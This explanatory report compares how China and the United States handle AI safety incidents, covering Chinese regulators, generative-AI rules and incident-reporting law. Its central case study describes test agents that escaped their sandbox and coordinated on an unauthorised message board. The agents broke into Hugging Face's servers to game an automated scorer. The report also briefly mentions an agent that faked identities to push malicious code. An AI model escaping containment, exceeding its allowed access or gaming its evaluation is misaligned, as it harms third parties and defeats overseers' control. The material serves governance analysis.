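# AI safety governance in China: incidents, disclosure and state response, compared with the United States

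## What is an AI safety incident, and how does the public learn of one?

AI safety governance consists of the laws, technical standards, official supervision and company practices meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is preventive, such as testing a model before release. The rest covers what people do after something goes wrong, and here the public records of China and the United States differ greatly. In the summer of 2026, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly disclosed that their own AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that no comprehensive federal law required these disclosures. No Chinese developer has published anything comparable. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity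 incidents to the authorities, but do not require anyone to inform the public.

The absence of such news from China could mean that nothing similar has happened there, or that something has and outsiders have not heard about it. Telling these apart requires some defined terms and some understanding of how such news becomes public.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a spreadsheet, an agent can open the file, search the web for missing figures and fill in the cells. Developers often train and test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. A typical sandbox is a virtual computer where the model can edit a slide presentation without accessing anything outside it.

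Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. In the best-known example, which Colville retells, OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's points to measure its progress. The boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hit the same three targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Loss of control, which is more serious, means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be an agent that copied itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and kept working after the developer shut down the original.

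In this report, an AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or crosses a boundary that its operators set. For example, an agent might break into another company's servers during a test. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident, but somebody stopped it or it happened to do no damage. In July 2026, during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a real person to accept malicious code into a public software project. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out in *Deviant Machines* that the outcome was harmless only because the person refused.

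Official definitions tend to be narrower. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD limits AI incidents to events involving actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit in the European Union's AI Act, where a "serious incident" means harm that has already occurred. California's law on the most capable models also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts cases of near harm in general.

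The definition matters because near misses may provide most of the evidence about AI safety. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite hospital data from Mansouri and colleagues (2016) in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Nobody yet knows whether AI failures follow a similar pattern, but if they do, a definition that requires harm excludes most of what developers could learn from. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

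### Reporting is not the same as disclosure

Reporting means telling a public authority about an incident, usually in confidence. Public disclosure means telling everyone, whether or not the law requires it. A company can do either without the other. It can also warn an affected business privately, which is strictly neither.

The main advantage of reporting is speed, because an authority can send help or alert other operators while the facts are still too uncertain to publish. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other cases. Reporting can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), who found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to American state attorneys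 general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent on average.

The authority that collects reports can often also impose fines, which gives people a reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim therefore doubt that one system can serve both learning and punishment. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator may not, with some exceptions, use the reports to penalise anyone. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, so confidentiality alone does not bring reports in. The railway result is more worrying for AI because developers compete hard and guard technical details. Fear for trade secrets can lead to under-reporting,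 according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which cites European aviation rules as a counterexample because they combine a duty to report with protection from punishment.

A confidential report also informs only the people with whom the authority shares it. Public disclosure reaches rival developers who may be running the same kind of test, businesses that may be the next target, and customers and investors who can apply pressure. There is some evidence that this pressure works. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), and AI providers reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit revealed them.

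Disclosure also has drawbacks. Injured parties can use a public admission in a lawsuit. An alarming first account may cause panic, and first accounts are often wrong in important details. A description of an unrepaired security flaw helps attackers, a danger that Wei and Heim also raise. That danger is a good reason to withhold technical details until engineers have fixed the flaw, but a much weaker reason to conceal the incident itself.

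### Four routes

The public can learn of an incident from the developer, the victim, an outside tester, a journalist, the state or an insider.

The developer usually knows the most about an incident, because it has the logs and knows which model was running and under what instructions. But it also has a great deal to lose from publication, and it can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Even so, most of what the public knows about misbehaving agents comes from developers. Lemieux and Abouzeid compiled a table of cases documented between February and September 2026, and twelve of its sixteen entries rely wholly or partly on a developer's own account.

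Victims see the damage and have users to warn, but they may not know whose system caused it. Two entries in the table draw on a victim's account. One is the Hugging Face case below. In the other, a volunteer programmer said that an AI agent published an attack on him after he rejected its contribution to a software project.

Outside testers need either access to the model or traces that its agents have left in public. The research laboratory Transluce used such traces to show that agents, some of which it linked to OpenAI, had probed public data services for weaknesses. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Journalists' contribution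 is harder to judge because Lemieux and Abouzeid left out cases supported only by press coverage.

A state can compel companies to hand over information and then decide what to make public. The British institute chose to publish an account of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and it is the only source in the table that gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Insiders can disclose what companies and governments do not, at some personal risk, but none of the sixteen entries rests on an insider's account.

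None names a Chinese developer either. But as Lemieux and Abouzeid warn, their collection contains only events that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how common such events are in China or anywhere else.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking skill. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work alone in sandboxes without internet access.

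They did neither. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that between 8 and 13 July roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 10 and 13 July.

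OpenAI had missed several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with these failures.

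The May and June events were the clearest warning anyone had. A law that counts only actual harm to others would probably not have required a report, because the events had not yet damaged another company's systems.

The public first learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried it out from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had examined more than 17,000 recorded events, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. Within days, it had both reported the incident to law enforcement and disclosed it to the public, but it still could not identify the model behind the attack, which was the most important fact.

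OpenAI did not know that either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Both companies had been investigating the same incident. That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an attack that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed to anyone. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

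It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have told the public about the break-in if Hugging Face had stayed silent. OpenAI's alert of 19 July did not depend on Hugging Face's announcement, so OpenAI might well have found out by itself. But by then the break-in was already news, other people were looking for the culprit, and Hugging Face held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky.

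On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and said that it was notifying service owners directly. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem on 29 July, and OpenAI staff described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood released their own 91-page report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report had a significant omission, the prompt that the researchers had given the agents.

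In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions. The outside inquiry by Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents could already produce the required answers and mainly wanted information about the automated scorer, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work. Like the boat in the lagoon, they were pursuing a score instead of doing the task as intended, but this time they went through another company's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer in use never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the attack gained them no points.

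The inquiry had limits. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They were unpaid and read more than a thousand transcripts, but they looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the three stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The inquiry is much better than a company's word alone, but it took place because OpenAI asked for it.

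OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models create the possibility of loss of control. The incident was at most a partial loss of control. Between 8 and 19 July, the company's security staff could not correct the agents because they did not understand what the agents were doing. Once they understood, they were able to shut the tests down.

Three of the four routes worked in this case. The victim published an account, the developer confirmed it, and outsiders examined the evidence. Each step depended on someone being free to speak and choosing to. Colville expects the developer's and the victim's routes to be less reliable in China, because serious incidents there must be reported to the authorities but not to the public. He adds that many Chinese laboratories have no policy to protect whistleblowers. A foreign company that caught a Chinese agent in its systems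 could still publish as Hugging Face did, regardless of Chinese rules, but foreign readers might never learn of a break-in at a Chinese company. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that each country knows little about the risks in what the other is building, and that Chinese agents will probably behave in worrying ways eventually.

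## Who governs AI safety in China?

No Chinese agency works only on AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most power over AI safety because it regulates online services, data and public AI services. CAC is both a state regulator and an office of the Communist Party. Its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, appears in some joint policy documents, such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Xi Jinping, the Party leader, chairs the commission.

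Xi's instructions therefore reach regulators through few intermediaries. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A year later, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China cited that speech when explaining a new policy on AI agents, in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Speeches do not bind companies, but ministries turn them into binding rules.

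### The bodies and their powers

| Body | Part in AI governance | Can it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes rules for public AI services, registers the services and inspects them | Yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, telecommunications, industry standards | Yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, review of foreign investment | Yes |
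| Ministry of Public Security | Policing, including cybercrime | Yes |
| Ministry of State Security | Counter-espionage and other threats to national security | Yes, under security laws |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and research ethics | Yes |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade and export controls | Yes |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Drafts AI safety standards and frameworks | Not by itself |
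| CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre | Monitors cyber threats, helps draft frameworks | Not by itself |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research and testing for MIIT | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Represents Chinese AI safety research abroad | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research, including safety research | No |
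| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the researcher Zeng Yi | Research and policy advice | No |
| Concordia AI | Private consultancy on AI safety | No |

Ministries often issue AI rules together. CAC alone published the draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), but six other regulators joined it in issuing the final version three months later. The six included the NDRC, MIIT and the ministries of public security and science, but not the ministries of commerce or state security.

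Some of the state's strongest powers over AI companies have little to do with safety. PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes how the government used its foreign-investment review to block the takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has written about AI mainly as a foreign threat. In September 2026 he warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, as reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, may freeze the assets of a foreign organisation that endangers China's cybersecurity with grave consequences. In principle that could include an American developer whose agents broke into a Chinese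 network, in an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

TC260 and CNCERT do the technical work for CAC. TC260 formally belongs to the national standards administration, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places both bodies under CAC. MIIT's technical arm is CAICT. MIIT also led a broader plan for AI standards, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), with CAC and the NDRC among its co-authors. Neither TC260 nor CAICT can fine anyone, but a TC260 test becomes compulsory in practice when a regulator uses it to decide whether a product may launch.

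The research bodies have influence because officials ask for their help. Sheehan and Singer found leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, in the acknowledgements of TC260's main framework on AI risk, so the companies help write the advice they later receive. CnAISDA is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the British AI Security Institute, at least as a partner for foreign governments. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, predicts that a new China-led international body, WAIO, will take over that role.

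### How a chatbot reaches the public

The main Chinese regulation on generative AI is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. The measures do not apply to a chatbot that only a company's own staff use. Despite the word "interim", they are binding, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them as a decree. Another translation, the CAC's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), gives the number as Decree No. 15.

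Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Hangzhou company could train its model, connect it to software tools and test it in a sandbox for months without registering anything under these measures. It would also stay exempt if it offered the chatbot only outside mainland China.

The exemption ends once the mainland public can use the chatbot, whether in an app or through a programming interface that other companies build on. Article 17 then requires a security assessment and a filing, through which the authorities assess and register the service. These requirements apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could sway opinion or help people organise, and a general-purpose public chatbot easily qualifies.

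TC260 set out the assessment requirements in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* of February 2024. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the chatbot, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

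Two further sets contain at least 500 questions each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in one set. The other set contains legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. This limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss any sensitive topic. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The letter T marks it as recommended, so it is formally voluntary, but a company that needs to register its chatbot has little choice but to follow it.

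The company can run the assessment itself or, under Chinese standards described by The Straits Times, commission an outside assessor. It submits the results to CAC's provincial office, which can also question the chatbot before passing the application to the national office. CAC publishes lists of registered services but not their test results, so the public can't find out how well a chatbot that passed did or which questions it failed. Under Article 19, officials and assessors must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

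After launch, if the company discovers illegal content, it must stop the chatbot from producing it, correct the model and tell the authorities. It must also run a complaints service for the public. A company that breaks the measures faces penalties under other laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

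The threat of suspension probably deters large AI developers more than fines do. Since January 2026, an ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties can face a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The old maximum was 100,000 yuan. The maximum for operators of critical infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. Even the new maximums are small for a large AI developer, whereas a suspended chatbot earns nothing and loses users to its rivals.

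### Content control came first

Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The 2023 measures fit that description. The first content requirement in Article 4 is to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", followed by a list of forbidden material that includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the nation's image. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of whatever the chatbot writes. Even the filing procedure comes from an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in their news and video feeds.

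The duty to file therefore depends on who uses a system and hardly at all on what it can do. A developer must file for a mediocre public chatbot, but not for a highly capable agent that only its own staff use. OpenAI's tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were internal, so the 2023 measures would not have covered them if a Chinese developer had run them. Other cybersecurity rules could have applied to the break-in itself.

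The question sets would not have helped much either, because they test what a chatbot writes, and OpenAI's agents caused trouble through their use of software tools. A model that refuses every forbidden political question could still be very good at breaking into servers.

Still, content control has given China some tools that are useful for AI safety. CAC already has a register of public models, a testing procedure that developers know, and the power to take a service offline. It could add questions about weapons or tests of hacking skill to that procedure without a new agency. Extending the procedure to unreleased models would be harder, because CAC and its co-signatories would have to narrow the research exemption they wrote.

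### How loss of control entered official texts

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least 2024, mostly in non-binding documents. The Straits Times traces the first explicit scenario to the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the cybersecurity committee TC260 published in September 2024. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which may explain why a cybersecurity committee wrote about AI safety.

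In Framework 1.0, the first version, TC260 described a future risk that AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It listed this risk last, under ethics, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The countermeasures for ethical risks began with filtering training data and checking outputs, which would do little to stop a system already copying itself to other computers.

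TC260 also used "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense. In a passage on self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and similar uses, the term meant that a system malfunctions because somebody has misused or attacked it. A Chinese official who promises to prevent loss of control may mean either.

Framework 1.0 has no legal force of its own. Geopolitechs compares it to a toolbox of general principles and countermeasures that regulators could later turn into rules. Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, has the same status. CNCERT organised the drafting under CAC's guidance, and CAC called it a "technical document" of TC260 in its announcement.

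The second version gave more weight to loss of control. According to The Straits Times, it added the possibility of a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in an AI system's intelligence, after which the system might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary that CAC later published on its website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

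Sheehan and Singer also point to an appendix on trustworthy AI that opens with human control, meaning that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" to halt a system quickly. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. Extreme risk was still only one of nearly thirty risks covered, and Sheehan and Singer doubt that it will displace content control as the Party's top priority.

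Framework 2.0 also covers the stage that the 2023 measures leave out. It gives developers more than 30 recommendations for research, deployment, operation and use, according to Geopolitechs. These include being able to return to an earlier version of a model during research, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keeping logs during operation. Following the recommendations would make a laboratory better prepared for misbehaving agents, but they are voluntary.

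That may change, because Chinese frameworks can become standards quickly. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale of use. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States, where the standards agency NIST published a comparable voluntary framework in January 2023.

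Regulators already had good reasons to want labelling, which is another form of content control, so the early results are weaker evidence of action on loss of control than their speed suggests. A compulsory standard for emergency shutdown, or for testing whether agents stay inside their sandboxes, would be much better evidence that the warnings in the frameworks affect what companies must do.

A few weeks later, on 28 October 2025, the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, added AI to a binding law by amending the Cybersecurity Law. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendment as putting AI governance into a fundamental national security law. Some committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for provisions on both innovation and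 risk prevention, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*.

The new Article 20, the strongest legal text of the four, is mostly about support for the industry. The state promises to back basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity. It also promises to improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. The article gives regulators a firm legal basis for later AI rules, but it is the vaguest of the four texts about the danger. It does not mention loss of control and places no duties on developers.

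On 8 May 2026 CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines are formally "implementation opinions", a type of policy document that sets tasks for government bodies and industry. They are part of a government campaign to spread the technology, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) also presents them as part of that campaign. But in CAC's published explanation, an official also cited privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and agents' "behavioral loss-of-control" as reasons for the guidelines.

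The guidelines divide an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone. An assistant might compare train times by itself but ask before buying a ticket. Users should keep the final say over all three kinds of decision. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* lists "loss of operational control" among technical risks such as data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. This risk is closer to a malfunction than to a machine seizing power, and closer to what agents have done so far.

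It is less clear how much the guidelines require of companies. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. But in the Geopolitechs translation, that passage is part of a programme for developing better tools, and the safety chapter contains no fines. CAC and the relevant ministry can be stricter in sensitive sectors, where they can decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws. For entertainment and office work, the three agencies rely mainly on companies' own assessments, information reporting and rules set by platforms.

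These categories depend on where people use an agent, so an experimental agent in a laboratory does not clearly fit any of them. The general principles cover research and development but impose no specific duty on it.

The three agencies also want to explore platforms where agents would have registered digital identities, linked to information about their developers. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was. Such a register might have helped it find out sooner, but only if the agent had shown a registered identity during the break-in.

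## What must a Chinese company report, and to whom?

A company in China must report a serious cybersecurity incident on its network to the authorities within at most four hours. The deadline comes from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which CAC issued in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. The 14 articles, translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, do not mention AI. They cover incidents with causes as varied as ransomware, floods and software faults, so whether they cover a misbehaving AI agent depends mostly on how much damage it does.

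China's Cybersecurity Law already required incident reporting before these measures. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes them as creating no new substantive obligations. The measures add a severity scale, deadlines and a list of recipients. In an official question-and-answer text, Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), CAC called compulsory reporting an international practice and cited the United States, the European Union, Australia and India as examples.

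### Who must report

The measures apply to every "network operator" that builds or runs a network in mainland China, or provides services through one. Operators include both owners and managers of networks, and almost any system of connected computers counts as a network. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, concludes that companies in any industry are likely to qualify.

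An AI laboratory is therefore covered before it has released anything. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt unreleased models, but the incident measures have no such exemption. A start-up that keeps an unregistered model in a sandbox still runs a network and must report serious damage to that network.

Companies must also require their security and maintenance contractors, by contract, to tell them about incidents. CAC encourages other organisations and individuals to report too, and has opened six channels, including a telephone hotline, a website and a mini-program in the messaging app WeChat. An engineer who saw an AI agent damage a network could call the hotline, but nothing in the 14 articles protects callers from retaliation by their employer.

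### How serious an incident must be

The measures define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or the data and applications in it, and that negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error, a defect or a natural disaster. An annex sorts incidents into four grades. The thresholds below come from *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025), a summary by another Chinese law firm, AnJie Broad.

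| Type of damage | Significant | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |
| Leak of personal information | Over 1 million people | Over 10 million people | 100 million people or more |
| Disruption of utilities or transport | Over 100,000 people | Over 1 million people | Over 10 million people |
| Share of residents affected | Over 30% of a prefecture | Over 50% of a prefecture | Over 50% of a province |
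| Complete failure of critical infrastructure | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
| Illegal content on the homepage of a government or key news site | 30 minutes or more | 2 hours or more | 6 hours or more |
| Views of that content | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

A prefecture is the level of government below a province, usually a city and its surroundings. An incident reaches a grade by crossing any one of that grade's thresholds, and anything below the "significant" column is a "general" incident. Five million yuan is about $700,000, so an outage that is expensive for a small company can still be a general incident.

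The thresholds for content are low by comparison. An incident is significant if hackers put illegal material on a city government's homepage and 10,000 people view it, while a leak of 900,000 people's personal information is not significant unless it crosses some other threshold. At least one threshold rose during drafting. The 2023 draft of the annex, *网络安全事件分级指南*, classed an incident as particularly major once it affected 30 per cent of a province's population, and the final version requires 50 per cent.

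Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report general incidents. Zhong Lun's guide says they need not. AnJie Broad is less sure. The official reporting website offers only the three higher grades, but the measures contain no explicit exemption for general incidents. The firm suggests that cautious companies may want to report them until CAC clarifies the point.

### Deadlines and recipients

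The reporting deadline depends on whose network is involved. According to CAC, the one-hour limit applies to incidents involving critical infrastructure. Some press coverage, such as Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents*, wrongly ties the limit to the most serious incidents.

| Network involved | Deadline | Who receives the first report | What happens if the grade is major or higher |
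|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure, such as a power company's control systems | 1 hour | The authority that protects that infrastructure, and the police | The authority tells CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within half an hour |
| Central Party and state bodies and their direct affiliates | 2 hours | The body's own cyberspace office | The office tells CAC within an hour |
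| Everyone else | 4 hours | CAC's provincial office | The provincial office tells national CAC within an hour |

Most AI developers probably belong in the last row. If a Beijing laboratory discovered a major incident at noon, CAC's Beijing office would have to know by four o'clock and the national office by five. If the company suspects a crime, it must also report the incident to the police.

Four hours is very little time to understand an incident involving AI agents. OpenAI needed days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the measures let a company start with the basic facts: the name of the organisation, the affected system, the time and place, the type and grade of incident, the harm and the steps taken so far. The likely cause, the route of the attack, clues to the attacker's identity and a forecast of further harm can follow.

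The deadline for supplying details missing from the first report is uncertain. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours, while both law firms' translations say only that the supplement must be "timely". The official form, in AnJie Broad's translation, sets a limit of 72 hours after the first report. A cautious company would supply the details within 24 hours.

The company must send a final report through the same channel within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The report covers the cause, the emergency response, the harm, who was responsible, what the company has repaired and what it has learned. Its contents are similar to those of the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, but the Chinese report goes to the authorities.

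Some industries have additional rules. MIIT's emergency plan for data security, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, covers industry and telecommunications and has its own four grades of incident. It defines an incident as tampering with, destroying, leaking, or illegally obtaining or using data in a way that harms national security, the public interest or someone's lawful rights. An AI agent copying another company's private code could fit that definition even if the financial loss was small.

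The 14 articles neither require a company to inform the public nor forbid it from doing so. Separately, the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to notify people whose data has leaked, unless it has effectively prevented the harm. The Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities, attacks or intrusions to follow state rules, so a Chinese company would need legal advice before publishing a detailed post-mortem.

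Investors may eventually learn more than the general public. Legal scholars Cao and Zhang (2026) report in *上市公司网络安全信息强制披露的逻辑基础与制度回应* that Chinese stock exchanges have begun to include cybersecurity in their disclosure guidelines for listed companies. They argue that voluntary disclosure supplies too little information, and they want companies to be required to disclose both incidents and how they manage cyber risk, with exceptions and with requirements that vary by industry and size.

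### Penalties and leniency

The incident measures set no fines, so regulators must use other laws. The heaviest penalties are in the Personal Information Protection Law. For a grave violation, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, and temporarily bar a responsible manager from senior posts. They could use that law after a leak of customer data, but if an AI agent escaped without touching personal data, they would more likely use the Cybersecurity Law, which has much lower fines.

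Ordinary enforcement may also be mild. Under the old version of the Cybersecurity Law, the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准* prescribed only a warning and an order to correct the problem if a company breached its security duties, including the duty to report, without causing harm. Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan applied if the company refused to comply or the breach did harm. The 2026 amendment raised the maximum fines.

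A company that reports late, leaves things out, lies or hides an incident faces heavier penalties if serious harm results, as do the individuals responsible. Officials who fail to pass reports on are also accountable. In Huanqiu's (2026) coverage of the amended law, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences welcomed the greater emphasis on personal responsibility, which he expects to make security staff more diligent. This emphasis could also make them more afraid to write down mistakes.

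The regulator has discretion to reduce or waive a company's penalty if the company took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. A company that reported promptly but failed to contain its agents might not qualify. AnJie Broad suspects that CAC's general penalty criteria give more scope for increasing penalties than for reducing them. CAC both receives reports and imposes penalties, unlike NASA, which collects safety reports from American pilots but does not penalize them.

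### Would an escaped agent count?

If a Chinese developer's agents had done what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, and the victim had been a hosting company in China, the early warnings would probably not have been reportable. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, they crossed a boundary their operators had set but caused no known harm to any network.

The outage in early July harmed a network, but a brief failure inside one laboratory hardly affects the economy. It would be a significant incident only if it cost more than 5 million yuan or crossed another threshold.

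It is less clear whether the break-in itself would have to be reported. A Chinese host would have to report it if it caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, or if the stolen files included "important data" and the theft posed a sufficiently serious threat. Important data is a legal category for data whose loss could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If neither condition were met, the attack could count as a general incident, however many agents took part.

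It is also unclear whether the developer would have to report at all. The measures are written for the operator of a damaged network, and here the damaged network belonged to someone else. The separate duty to report to the police covers suspected crimes, but the developer's lawyers could argue that no crime had occurred because nobody at the company intended a break-in. If the victim was abroad, they could also argue that the incident had no negative effect on China's state, society or economy.

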